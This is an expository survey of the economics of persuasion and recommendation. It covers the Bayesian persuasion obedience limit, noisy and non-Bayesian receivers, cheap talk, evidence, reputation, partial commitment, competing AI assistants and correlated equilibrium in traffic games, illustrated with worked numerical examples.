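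Let R₀, the uninformed benchmark, be the person's average score from guessing on the prior alone. The informed benchmark is n. We ask how high the person's score, R, can be when the sender uses a rule that is best for itself.

The proof first bounds the sum of the two scores on a single bit. If the bit is 1, both sides score a point when the guess is "1", and neither scores when it is "0". If the bit is 0, exactly one side scores. The two scores therefore add up to at most 1 plus the value of the bit. Over the whole string, R plus the sender's score is at most n plus the expected number of ones, so a higher guaranteed score for the sender lowers the maximum the person can score.

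Yachbes and Tardos give a rule that guarantees the sender a good score. The sender draws a decoy string from the same prior as the real one and shows the person both without saying which is real, so each is equally likely to be the real one. If either string has a 1 in some position, the real bit is 1 with probability at least one half, and the person can do no better than guess "1". If a bit is 1 with probability p, the person therefore guesses "1" with probability 1 − (1 − p)², which is 0.51 when p is 0.3.

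The sender's best rule must do at least as well as the decoy. Combining this with the limit on the total score gives

R ≤ (n + R₀) / 2.

The person can therefore gain at most half of what full information would add. Guessing from the prior gets at least half the bits right on average, so R₀ is at least n/2, and R is at most 3/2 times R₀.

If the bits are independent, the person gains nothing, because the sender can treat each bit as a separate purchase and mix just enough zeros in with the ones, as with the 3/7 rule. If the bits are nearly independent, the gain is small. For example, if every string is at least 95 percent as likely as it would be with independent bits, the person gains at most 0.05n.

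Correlation between the bits can help the person because a message that hides one bit may reveal others. Yachbes and Tardos construct a prior over six strings of six bits each, for which R₀ is 3.1. The sender uses one message only for the strings 100101 and 100110, which agree in the first four places, so a person who gets this message knows those four bits for certain. The person can score up to 3.9 under the sender's best rule, which is 39/31 (about 1.26) times R₀. The lowest upper bound on this ratio that holds for every prior is between 39/31 and 3/2, but nobody has determined its exact value.

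These results put an upper limit on what the person can get when the sender optimises for itself. Where several rules are equally good for the sender, they assume it picks the one that is best for the person. Despite the paper's title, they don't guarantee the person any gain, and the only guarantee is the floor from obedience, R₀.

### Agents that choose or update imperfectly

The 3/7 rule leaves the shopper exactly indifferent, so it relies on the shopper making no mistakes. In *quantal response*, a common model of noisy choice, people choose better actions more often but not always. Suppose a shopper who expects a payoff of x from buying does so with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−5x)). With an expected payoff of 0.2, for example, the shopper buys 73 percent of the time.

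The step in the recommender's payoff graph then becomes an S-shaped curve, and the best line touches it at a belief of about 0.68. The recommender should lower q to about 0.21, which yields sales of 0.38 and leaves the shopper with a payoff of about 0.13. If it kept q at 3/7, half of the shoppers who heard "buy" would not buy, and sales would be 0.30, the same as with honest advice.

An agent may also respond only approximately, taking any action with an expected payoff within some tolerance of the best. With a tolerance of 0.1, a recommender that plans for the worst case has to raise the shopper's belief to 0.55 to be sure of a sale. It then sells 55 percent of the time, and the shopper gains 0.05 on average. If shoppers instead use the tolerance in the recommender's favour, they buy at any belief of 0.45 or higher and lose 0.07 on average. Uncertainty about the agent's prior has a similar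 effect to fear of mistakes. In *Persuasion with unknown beliefs* (Kosterina, 2022), a sender that prepares for the least favourable prior hedges.

Other agents choose correctly but update their beliefs incorrectly. In *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, de Clippel and Zhang (2022) show that the graph method still works for a large class of such errors, including every updating rule under which the agent's belief is a fixed distortion of the correct posterior. The sender plots its payoff against the correct posterior, given what the agent will do with the distorted one, and finds the concave envelope as before.

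In one widely used model of such errors, people judge the odds that a product is good to be (evidence ratio)^β × (prior odds)^α. The evidence ratio of a message is its probability when the product is good divided by its probability when the product is bad, which is 1/q for "buy". Bayes' rule is the case where both exponents are 1. People with α below 1 neglect base rates, and people with β below 1 underreact to evidence. With prior odds of 3/7, the shopper follows the recommendation if q is at most (3/7)^(α/β).

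| How the shopper updates | Highest q the shopper will follow | Sales | Shopper's true average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Neglects the base rate (α = 1/2, β = 1) | 0.65 | 0.76 | −0.16 |
| Underreacts to evidence (α = 1, β = 1/2) | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Moves only 2/7 of the way from the prior to the correct posterior | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Base-rate neglect leaves the shopper worse off than with no information, which can't happen to a shopper who knows the rule and updates correctly. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore suggest that if persuasion systematically harms people, limited rationality may be the cause.

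The stubborn shopper in the last row does as well as they would with a perfectly honest recommender, because only certainty will persuade them to buy. A shopper any more stubborn would never buy, and would get 0. De Clippel and Zhang find the same pattern in a model with a continuous range of product quality. A bias against the product raises the buyer's true payoff, up to the best possible level, but a buyer with too strong a bias is impossible to persuade.

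The argument that a recommender need only recommend actions can also fail when agents update incorrectly. Suppose a laptop is equally likely to have a great battery, a great screen or neither. A shopper who buys it gains 1 in the first two cases and loses 3 in the third. The shop says "great battery" or "great screen" when that is true, and says one of the two at random when neither is true.

By Bayes' rule, a laptop with either label is good with probability 2/3, so buying loses 1/3 on average. But a shopper who overreacts to evidence, with β = 2, puts the probability at 4/5 and buys every time. If the shop instead labeled every laptop "buy", the shopper would learn nothing and wouldn't buy. De Clippel and Zhang show that with three or more states, merging messages can change the agent's choice in this way whenever β differs from 1.

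The timing of messages may matter too. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, note that releasing information in steps never helps the sender against a receiver who updates correctly, but find that it often helps against one who doesn't. For example, if the shopper who neglects base rates applies the same faulty formula to every message, the recommender could first send two messages that contain no information. Each would reduce the influence of the prior, and the shopper would then follow a recommendation with q as high as 0.90.

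### What experiments find

In the laboratory, senders don't make full use of commitment. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, had people play sender and receiver, and varied how firmly senders were committed and whether the information was verifiable. When receivers can't verify messages, a sender without commitment has little credibility, so commitment should let more information through. When messages are verifiable, commitment should let less through. Without it, receivers treat silence as bad news and senders end up revealing what they know, but a committed sender can plan to stay vague.

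Participants' behaviour shifted in the predicted directions, but not always by the predicted amounts. Some senders behaved as if they had no commitment, which Fréchette and colleagues call "commitment blindness". These senders revealed too much when information was verifiable and too little when it wasn't. A shop run by such a sender would recommend more bad products than the obedience limit allows, and so lose sales.

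In *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, Galat and Rizoiu (2026) tested the obedience limit in a larger experiment. They entered automated sellers in a competition where software agents and people trade with each other. In each game, a seller offered the same buyer 20 units, one at a time, and recommended every high-quality unit and a share q of the low-quality ones. The experimenters randomly set q to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 in 7,391 games.

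In these games, the gain in the formula for the limit on q is a high-quality unit's value minus its price, and the loss is the price. If the formula gives 1 or more, buying every unit is worthwhile even without advice, so buyers should accept a seller that recommends everything. Otherwise, they should stop buying from such a seller.

When the formula gave at least 1, sellers who recommended everything sold 80.7 percent of their units, while honest sellers sold 61.3 percent. The difference of 19.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 14.7 to 24.1) was 52 percent of what the theory predicts for buyers who reason correctly. When the formula gave less than 1, recommending everything reduced sales by 6.7 percentage points.

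The limit correctly predicted the direction of both effects, but buyers reacted much less than they should have. In the games below the limit, many kept buying from sellers whose recommendations carried no information, which lost them money on average. The real limit may also be stricter than the formula implies. In a later comparison without random assignment, recommending everything seemed to reduce sales when the formula gave a value between 1 and 2.

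The buyers were a changing mix of software agents and people, so these figures don't describe language models in particular. The statistics also treat games as independent, although the same buyers could appear in many of them. The sellers never committed to or announced a value of q, so buyers could only infer it from how earlier units had turned out. Purchases from the sellers that recommended everything fell from 78 percent in the first round to 46 percent by the sixth.

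## Recommenders that cannot commit, and competition between recommenders

The automated sellers in Galat and Rizoiu's experiment never committed to a rule, and most real shops don't either. Without commitment, a shop won't follow the 3/7 rule. Suppose shoppers believe it does and buy whenever it says "buy". When the product is bad, the rule requires the shop to say "don't buy" four times in seven and lose the sale. Saying "buy" instead would earn it 1, so it says "buy" every time. Shoppers who expect this learn nothing from the recommendation, still think the product is good with probability 0.3, and don't buy.

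*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) uses the courtroom version of this example, with the same numbers, to show that a sender who knows the state and is free to choose its message won't follow the rule. The shop won't give honest advice either, because it would gain by lying to shoppers who believed it was honest. Sales fall from 0.6 to 0. The shop would be better off if it were unable to lie, since honest advice would bring sales of 0.3.

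Economists call advice *cheap talk* when giving it has no direct effect on the recommender's payoff, the agent can't verify it, and the recommender hasn't committed to a rule. In a cheap-talk equilibrium, the recommender sends only messages that serve it best in the current state, given how the agent responds, and the agent responds as well as it can, given what each message reveals. There is always an equilibrium in which the agent ignores every message and the recommender has no reason to make them informative. *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) treats ignoring the advice as the agent's fallback. It is harder to determine whether there is also an equilibrium in which the advice conveys information.

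### When the recommender wants a little more than the agent does

Suppose a shopper is deciding how much to spend on a laptop, on a scale from 0 to 1. The right amount, θ, depends on technical details that only the shop understands, and the shopper considers every value on the scale equally likely. If the shopper spends a, the shopper's loss is (a − θ)² and the shop's loss is (a − θ − b)², so the shop wants the shopper to spend b more than the right amount. This is the standard example of the theory Crawford and Sobel (1982) developed in *Strategic Information Transmission*.

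Let b be 0.1. Exact advice can't last, because if the shopper believed the shop's numbers, the shop would add 0.1 to each. A shopper who knew this would subtract 0.1, and the shop would then add more.

Vague advice can survive. Suppose the shop says only "low" or "high", depending on whether θ is below or above some cut-off x. The shopper responds to "low" with the middle of the lower interval, x/2, and to "high" with the middle of the upper one, (1 + x)/2. For the shop to tell the truth on both sides of the cut-off, it must be indifferent between the two messages when θ is exactly x. Its ideal amount there, x + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two responses:

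x + b = 1/4 + x/2, which means x = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3. The shopper spends 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". At θ = 0.3, the shop wants the shopper to spend 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. At θ = 0.2, it wants the shopper to spend 0.3, which is closer to 0.15, so it truthfully says "low".

The same indifference condition makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. Three intervals therefore fit only if b is below 1/12, and two only if b is below 1/4. If b is 1/4 or more, the shop can convey nothing.

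| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Cut-offs | Share of the shopper's expected loss that the advice removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

Crawford and Sobel prove that, under fairly general assumptions, the sender reveals only which interval the state lies in, in every equilibrium. Their proof contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected without changing the theorem. The table shows the most informative equilibrium for each bias. Less informative equilibria also exist, so a small bias makes good advice possible but doesn't guarantee it.

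The shop loses from this vagueness too. Its expected loss is the shopper's expected loss plus b², so it would like the shopper to know θ exactly, whatever the size of b. If it could commit, it would disclose everything, like the lobbyist whose ideal policy moves closely with the facts, whereas without commitment it discloses nothing when b = 0.3.

### When the recommender always wants the same thing

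The shop in the laptop example can convey some information because it wants a higher amount when θ is higher, so it doesn't always want to exaggerate. A shop that earns 1 per sale wants a sale whatever θ is. Lipnowski and Ravid study senders like this in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (2020). As *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) explains, such a sender must expect the same payoff from every message it sends in equilibrium, since it would otherwise stop sending the ones with lower payoffs.

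In the purchase example, this rules out any sales. If one message led to a sale with positive probability, every message would have to, so the shopper would have to believe after every message that the product is good with probability at least 0.5. This is impossible because these beliefs must average to 0.3.

Such a sender can sometimes say something credible when the agent has more than two actions. Suppose exactly one of two laptop brands, X and Y, is sound, and each is equally likely to be the sound one. A sound laptop is worth 1 to the shopper and a faulty one is worth -2, so the shopper buys a brand only if it is sound with probability at least 2/3. The shop earns 1 from selling X and 0.5 from selling Y.

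If shoppers always followed its advice, the shop would always recommend X. Suppose the shop instead recommends X whenever X is sound and half the time when Y is. After "X", the shopper believes X is sound with probability 2/3, which leaves them indifferent between buying and not buying, so they might buy only half the time. After "Y", the shopper is certain that Y is sound and always buys. Both messages then earn the shop 0.5 on average, so it is willing to send either one. Lipnowski and Ravid describe this as gaining credibility by degrading self-serving information.

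The shopper gains 0.25 on average, the same as if the shop could commit to this rule. The shop, however, earns less because it cannot commit. With commitment, it could count on shoppers to buy X every time and would earn 0.875.

On a graph of the sender's payoff against the agent's belief, commitment yields the concave envelope and cheap talk yields the lower *quasiconcave envelope*, the lowest curve above the graph that never falls and then rises again. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) examines whether a sender can still reach the quasiconcave envelope when the receiver has slight private information. It also cites a discouraging result by Diehl and Kuzmics, who find that no informative equilibrium survives in a related model where the receiver is uncertain about the sender's payoffs. The laptop equilibrium also depends on shoppers knowing the shop's payoffs. They must buy X exactly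 half the time because the shop earns exactly half as much on Y, and few shoppers know a shop's margins that well.

### Evidence

A shop that can prove its claims doesn't need shoppers to trust it. In Titova and Zhang's model, the sender can make any true statement about the state, however vague, but can't make a false one.

With only good and bad products, this forces the shop to be honest. A shop with a good product proves it and makes the sale, so shoppers conclude that a product without proof is bad and don't buy it. The shop sells 0.3, half of what it could sell with commitment, and the shopper gets the informed benchmark of 0.3.

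Evidence protects the shopper less when quality varies more finely. Suppose quality is a score, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and buying a product is worth its score minus 70 to the shopper. As before, 30 percent of products are worth buying. The shop puts a badge meaning "scored at least 40" on every product that qualifies. These products score 70 on average, so the shopper is just willing to buy them.

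A shop whose product scored 35 can't use the badge. A shop whose product scored 95 could prove more but doesn't need to, because it already gets the sale. The shop therefore sells 60 percent of its products, as many as it could sell if it were able to commit, and the shopper gains nothing.

Titova and Zhang prove that when the agent has two actions and the state varies continuously, some equilibrium always gives the sender its full commitment payoff. The same is approximately true when there are many separate states, each unlikely. They also show how a sender could restore the 3/7 rule when there are only two levels of quality. If every product has a serial number, a published list could include all the good products and three sevenths of the bad ones, and the shop could prove that a product is on the list.

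In another equilibrium, shoppers assume the worst that a claim allows, so they treat "at least 40" as 40 and refuse to buy. The shop then has to prove a score of at least 70 to make a sale. It sells only the 30 percent of products that are worth buying, and shoppers gain an average of 4.5 points per product. The products and tests are the same as in the badge equilibrium, so a law requiring truthful claims doesn't determine which equilibrium shoppers get.

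The shopper is better protected when choosing how much to buy. Titova and Zhang recall the classic result that the seller reveals everything if the shopper can buy any quantity and the seller always wants to sell more. A seller with a score of 95 sells more by distinguishing itself from one with a score of 90, and the same holds for sellers with lower scores.

### Reputation

A shop may also be honest if later shoppers can see how its past recommendations turned out. In the example with good and bad products, suppose that a new shopper arrives each week and knows whether the shop has ever recommended a bad product. If it has, nobody believes it again. An honest shop expects 0.3 sales a week. If it values a sale next week at δ times a sale today, its future sales are worth 0.3δ/(1 − δ). A lie gains one sale today but loses all future sales, so the shop does better by being honest if δ is above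 10/13, about 0.77.

This kind of record can't sustain the 3/7 rule, however patient the shop is. Under that rule, the shop recommends bad products only some of the time, and it will do that only if recommending one is worth the same to it as not recommending it. Each bad sale must therefore cost the shop as much in future sales as it brings in today. Bad sales then add nothing to the shop's total, so its average can't rise above the 0.3 it earns from good products.

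The badge for scores of at least 40 doesn't have this problem because it involves no randomness. A single badged product that turns out to score 35 exposes the shop, so a shop with δ above 0.625 would keep to the rule. Reputation and evidence can both enforce a sharp threshold, even one that gives the shopper no benefit, but neither can make a shop randomize honestly when nobody can observe how it does so.

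Models differ in how much receivers can observe. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment*, describe a model by Best and Quigley in which a long-lived sender's messages change a public record of its accuracy, and so its future credibility. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) makes the much stronger assumption that each side can essentially observe the other's full strategy after every round, including the probabilities. Under that assumption, a patient shop could sustain the 3/7 rule because shoppers would notice if it changed q, but real shoppers see reviews at best.

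### Partial commitment

A recommender may also be committed only some of the time. For example, a shop may have an honest ranking algorithm that its marketing staff sometimes override. Zhang and Li cite earlier work by Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, in which a sender uses a study to persuade and has some chance to influence it. In Zhang and Li's own model, an installed policy binds the sender with probability ρ. Otherwise the sender chooses the message itself, and the receiver can't tell which happened.

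Whenever the shop is free to choose, it says "buy". Shoppers hear "don't buy" only when the shop follows the installed policy, so they hear it about at most a share ρ of the bad products. The 3/7 rule requires "don't buy" for 4/7 of the bad products, so ρ must be at least 4/7. At exactly 4/7, the installed policy has to be completely honest, and all the misleading recommendations come from overrides.

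If the probability that the policy binds is below 4/7, the shop sells nothing. With an honest policy that binds half the time, for example, the shop would recommend half of the bad products, and a shopper who followed its advice would lose 0.05 on average. Above 4/7, the shop can choose a less honest policy and still make sales, so its payoff jumps from 0 to its full 0.6. The shopper gets 0 on either side of 4/7 unless someone other than the shop chooses the policy. An honest policy that binds 90 percent of the time would give the shopper 0.23.

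Shoppers also need to know how misleading the mixture is. In Zhang and Li's model, a trusted certifier first publishes a sample of past recommendations together with the true states. The receiver doesn't need to know which recommendations came from the policy and which from overrides, because only the overall frequencies affect the decision. If the sample is large enough and the rule leaves the receiver strictly better off following than not, the two sides very probably reach an equilibrium in which the receiver follows. The result requires that the sender can't tamper with the sample and that the system stays the same afterwards. Zhang and Li say they don't show why a sender would install such a policy.

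### Rival recommenders

A shopper who doubts one recommender can ask another. Gentzkow and Kamenica extended Bayesian persuasion to several senders who commit to their rules at the same time. They argued that full disclosure, if possible, is then always an equilibrium, because when two senders both reveal everything, neither can change what the receiver knows by changing only its own rule. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument.

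That argument doesn't rule out worse equilibria. No worse equilibrium exists if each recommender can add information to whatever the others reveal, and if at least one of them gains by revealing more whenever something relevant is still hidden.

Suppose a seller earns 1 if the shopper buys the product and a rival earns 1 if the shopper doesn't. If the shopper's belief is between 0 and 0.5, the seller gains by revealing more, because the shopper might then buy. If the belief is at least 0.5 but below 1, the rival gains by revealing more, because the shopper might then decide not to buy. One of them therefore gains by revealing more unless the shopper is already certain, so the shopper learns the truth and gets 0.3.

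Now suppose both recommenders earn 1 whenever a shopper buys. Under the 3/7 rule, shoppers either know that the product is bad or are only just willing to buy, and neither recommender gains by telling them more. The second opinion doesn't help shoppers in this equilibrium, because both recommenders want to hide the same thing.

### When biased assistants add up to an aligned one

Some recommenders fall between these two extremes, caring partly about the user and partly about something else. Collina and colleagues study a user who can consult several AI assistants, each built by a company with its own objective. Each company commits to a *conversation rule*, which determines how its assistant replies at every point in a conversation. Collina and colleagues argue that training and deploying a model with fixed weights amounts to such a commitment. The user knows the rules, talks to the assistants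 and then acts.

Their main assumption is that some weighted average of the companies' utilities comes close to the user's. Write u(a, y) for the user's utility from action a in state y, and Uᵢ(a, y) for company i's, both on a scale from 0 to 1. There must be weights wᵢ that are never negative and add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every action and every state.

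The user's utility lies within ε of the convex hull of the companies' utilities, apart from a constant shift. No single company's utility needs to be close to the user's.

Their example is a doctor who consults assistants built by drug companies. Each assistant prefers better treatment but also favours its own company's drugs. Suppose there are three companies, and each assistant gets an extra 0.3 in utility when the doctor prescribes its company's drug. The average of the assistants' utilities is then the patient's benefit plus 0.1, whichever of the three drugs the doctor prescribes. The constant absorbs the 0.1, so ε is 0 even though every assistant is badly biased.

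The first of the three main theorems applies when an assistant that shared the user's objective could lead the user to the best action. In every equilibrium between the companies, the user then gets at least what that aligned assistant would provide, minus 2ε.

1. Any company could switch to the conversation rule of a perfectly aligned assistant. The user would then learn the best action and take it, whichever company had switched.
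2. In equilibrium, no company gains by switching.
3. The weighted average of the companies' utilities therefore doesn't rise if one of them switches.
4. That average is within ε of the user's utility, apart from the constant. So the user can't gain more than 2ε from the switch either, and must already be doing almost as well.

Nobody has to know the weights, because the proof needs only that they exist.

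The second theorem drops the requirement that an aligned assistant could identify the exact best action. In each round, the user now honestly reports how good each action seems and, after the last round, chooses by quantal response, the model of noisy choice described earlier. The user's and the assistants' information must also be *substitutes*, which roughly means that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. For example, two thermometer readings of the same room are substitutes, unlike two halves of a password.

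The user's guaranteed payoff is then the best possible payoff minus 2ε and terms for noisy choice and imperfect estimates. These terms shrink so slowly that, with two actions and ε = 0, it takes on the order of 10²³ rounds of conversation to bring the bound on the user's loss below a quarter of the utility scale. The user might do far better in a real conversation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

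In the third theorem, the user evaluates all the assistants in advance and then uses only the best one, as an employer might before signing a contract. The user again gets at least the aligned assistant's value minus 2ε, but without any assumption about the information. If the user got less, any company could win the user over by offering the aligned rule, and the averaging argument shows that at least one would want to.

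These results depend on competition between the recommenders. Collina and colleagues give an example with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer whose utilities add up exactly to the judge's. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. If each lawyer acts as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict anyway, and the defence lawyer sends the same message for half of the guilty defendants as for all the innocent ones. The judge hears both lawyers and gets 5/3 on average, the same as by convicting everyone without listening, but would get 2 with full information.

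### How well the condition fits real models

Collina and colleagues tested how closely a weighted mix of language models can match a user. For MovieLens, a set of film ratings, the average human rating of each film served as the user's rating, and the assistants were 100 versions of a prompt that asked a model to rate films like an average viewer. For ETHICS, a set of moral scenarios, GPT-4.1 mini's judgments of 1,000 cases served as the user's, and the assistants were the same model with 100 rephrased prompts.

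Compared with the best single assistant, the best weighted mix reduced the mean squared error by about 75 percent on MovieLens and 52 percent on ETHICS. When the weights had to add up to 1, the reductions were about 71 and 52 percent. A simple average did poorly, and on MovieLens it did worse than the best single assistant.

The third test used OpinionQA, which contains answers to American opinion surveys from individual people and nine language models. On the four survey panels reported, with 50 randomly chosen respondents from each, the best mix of models with non-negative weights consistently matched people better than the best single model.

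These tests support the general idea but don't establish the condition. The theorems require the mix to be close for every action and state, whereas the tests measure average error, which can be small even if the mix is far off in a few important cases. The ETHICS test contains no human judgements, so it shows only that one model's answers to many prompts can approximate its answers to another prompt. None of the simulated assistants on MovieLens or ETHICS had anything to sell.

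Collina and colleagues also show that the condition holds if each company aims for the user's utility and misses at random, but this takes many companies. With 10 actions and 100 states, their formula requires about 2,120 independent assistants to keep ε at or below 0.05 with 95 percent probability. A real market has far fewer, and models trained on similar data are likely to share some of their errors.

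In simulated markets with up to six assistants, the user always did at least as well as the theory predicts. Adding a second assistant usually helped considerably.

### Where the guarantee weakens

A bias that all the companies share doesn't cancel out. Suppose the doctor can also prescribe nothing. The average of the three companies' utilities now includes an extra 0.1 for every drug but not for prescribing nothing, and no single constant can account for both. The smallest possible ε is 0.05, so the guarantee falls by 0.1. The assistants can still compete over which drug is best, but all of them are biased towards prescribing a drug rather than nothing.

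The condition also fails if the companies don't care about the user's outcome at all. The seller and rival from earlier each prefer one action regardless of the state, so no weighted average of their utilities distinguishes a good product from a bad one. The theorem guarantees nothing in this case, but the shopper still learned everything, so the convex-hull condition is sufficient but not necessary for competition to work.

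The third theorem also assumes that a company's payoff depends on what the user does, whether or not the user picked its assistant. If two shops both profit from any sale, neither gains by offering more honest advice than the 3/7 rule gives. But if only the shop that the shopper picks earns anything, each can win every shopper by setting q slightly below the other's, so both keep lowering q until they are honest.

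This undercutting works only if shoppers can tell the two shops apart. If one is completely honest and the other recommends 5 percent of its bad products, about one in ten of the second shop's recommended products is bad. A shopper would have to buy 21 of them to have a 90 percent chance of getting at least one bad product. A heavily biased shop can therefore lose customers quickly, but small biases may survive competition unless someone publishes test results like those of Zhang and Li's certifier. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that they assume users make the best possible use of the assistants and draw correct conclusions from what they hear.

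Even a user with all the facts may be unable to do the calculation. Collina and colleagues cite Hossain and co-authors (2024), who proved that with several senders, both the receiver's best response and the senders' equilibrium are computationally hard to find in the worst case. The markets Collina and colleagues studied were small enough to search exhaustively.

This difficulty may be less serious for the companies than it seems. The proof of the first theorem uses only the fact that no company gains by switching to the aligned rule, so each company needs to check only that alternative. The difficulty is more serious on the user's side, because the proof assumes that the user responds optimally to whatever rules the companies choose.

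All three theorems also assume commitment. Collina and colleagues suggest that cheap talk may become the better model as AI agents retain more memory and change over time, and competition between recommenders can then stop helping the agents who follow them. Suppose the seller and the rival from earlier can say whatever they like after learning the product's quality. They face the same contest whether the product is good or bad, so the chance of a sale must be the same in both cases. A shopper who is as likely to buy a bad product as a good one loses on average, so the shopper ignores both the seller and the rival and buys nothing.

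Having a rival helps shoppers again if both the seller and the rival can prove what they know, because the seller will prove which products are good and the rival will prove which are bad. The badge for scores of at least 40 would then stop working, since the rival would show shoppers which of the badged products had scored below 70.

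## Recommendations to several agents whose choices affect each other

A driver who hears a recommendation, unlike the shopper in the purchase example, has to work out what the recommender has probably told other people and whether they will follow their recommendations.

### Correlated equilibrium

Suppose two drivers approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends. Each can yield or dare to drive on. Game theorists call this game chicken. Each cell below gives the row driver's payoff first.

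| | Other driver yields | Other driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Dare** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Chicken has three. In two of them, one driver dares and the other yields, for a total payoff of 9. In the third, each driver independently yields with probability 2/3. Yielding then has an expected payoff of 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 4.67, and daring has the same expected payoff, 7 × 2/3 = 4.67, so neither driver can gain by changing. The expected total for the two drivers is 9.33.

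A recommender can improve on all three. It picks one of the outcomes in which at least one driver yields, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver only their own part. Both drivers know these probabilities. A driver who hears "dare" can infer that the other heard "yield", and gets 7 by daring instead of 6 by yielding. A driver who hears "yield" knows only that the other is equally likely to have heard "yield" or "dare", so yielding is worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and daring is worth (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both drivers do best by following the recommendation, and each gets (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 on average.

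A rule like this is a *correlated equilibrium*: each player does best to follow their own recommendation if the others follow theirs. For every player, every recommendation m and every other action a′, it must satisfy

Σ P(m, r) × [u(m, r) − u(a′, r)] ≥ 0,

where r is the combination of recommendations that the other players receive, and the sum runs over all such combinations. This is the obedience inequality for a single agent, with the other players' recommendations in place of the state. Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1974. In 1987, as Bergemann and Morris recount, he argued that it describes how people play if they share a prior and it is common knowledge that all of them are rational. If payoffs also depend on an uncertain state, the sum runs over the states too, and the result is a Bayes correlated equilibrium.

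Because the inequalities are linear in the probabilities, a linear programme again finds the best rule. In chicken, that rule tells both drivers to yield with probability 1/2, only the first with probability 1/4, and only the second with probability 1/4. Each driver then gets 5.25 on average.

### An obedient rule that leaves both drivers worse off

The same inequalities also allow harmful rules. For example, the recommender could tell only the first driver to dare with probability 0.4, only the second with probability 0.4, and both with probability 0.2, never telling both to yield.

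A driver who hears "yield" knows the other will dare, so yielding gives 2 and daring gives 0. A driver who hears "dare" assigns probability 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 to the other having heard "yield". Daring and yielding then both have an expected payoff of 4.67, so the driver has no reason to disobey.

| Rule | Both yield | Each one-sided outcome | Both dare | Average payoff per driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
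| Best obedient rule | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 5.25 |
| Equal chances, no mutual daring | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 5 |
| No recommender, both choose at random | 4/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 4.67 |
| Worst obedient rule | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.6 |

The worst obedient rule gives the two drivers a total of 7.2, less than they get in any Nash equilibrium. A recommender that earned money from every collision, such as a towing firm, would choose this rule because no obedient rule causes more collisions.

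An agent on its own can't lose on average by following an obedient rule, but here both drivers do. The proof of the single-agent floor shows that following is at least as good as always taking any fixed action, and that is still true here. Under the worst rule, the other driver yields 40 percent of the time, so always yielding is worth 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.6, no more than following. Without a recommender, the other driver yields two thirds of the time, and always yielding is worth 4.67. The recommender lowers that value by making the other driver yield less often.

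A driver who ignores the recommender while the other keeps following it still gets at most 3.6. To do better, both would have to ignore it. The only floor left is the payoff a driver can guarantee whatever the other does, which in chicken is the 2 from always yielding.

### A road network where the best advice is not obedient

In chicken, the recommender can improve on the Nash equilibria if it wants to, but in some games it can't. The standard example is a small road network known as the Braess paradox, which *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) uses to study route advice.

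Two of the roads slow down with traffic, and the travel time on each equals the fraction of all drivers who use it. Two other roads always take one unit of time. The upper route is a congestible road followed by a fixed-time road, and the lower route is a fixed-time road followed by the other congestible road. A link in the middle, which takes no time, lets drivers cross from the upper route to the lower one, so that they use both congestible roads and neither fixed-time road.

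If half the drivers take each side route, every trip takes 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, which is the lowest possible average. If everyone crosses, each congestible road carries all the traffic and every trip takes 1 + 1 = 2. If a share c of drivers crosses and the rest split evenly between the side routes, the average travel time is 1.5 + c²/2.

A recommender that wants the best outcome for the group would send half the drivers along each side route. But a driver told to take the upper route can cross instead, replacing a road that takes 1 unit of time with one that takes about 0.5. This cuts the driver's total travel time from 1.5 to about 1, so the recommendation isn't obedient.

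More elaborate rules can't fix this. A driver on the upper route who crosses instead saves 1 minus the cost of the lower congestible road. That saving is never negative, and it is zero only if every other driver uses that road. Following a recommendation to take the upper route is therefore optimal only if the driver is certain that nobody else is on it, and the same is true of the lower route. With 100 drivers, an obedient rule can send at most one along each side route. At least 98 must cross, and the average cost is at least 1.98.

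Closing the link would lower the cost to 1.5. A toll of slightly more than 0.5 for crossing it would do the same, because nobody would then cross. Both measures change the drivers' payoffs or options, which a recommender can't do by advice alone. Carissimo and colleagues note that in this network the cost under selfish driving is 4/3 of the cost under coordinated driving (2/1.5), the worst ratio possible when costs rise linearly with traffic.

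### When traffic consists of many small drivers

The limit on the recommender in this network is an example of a general result. *Correlated Equilibria in Large Anonymous Bayesian Games* (Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala, 2021) studies games with very many players, each too small to affect the others noticeably. Carissimo and colleagues cite it for the finding that correlated equilibria coincide with Nash equilibria in large congestion games. Recommendations that drivers have an incentive to follow can then produce only the Nash equilibria that drivers could reach by themselves, or a random choice among them, and all of these equilibria have the same travel times.

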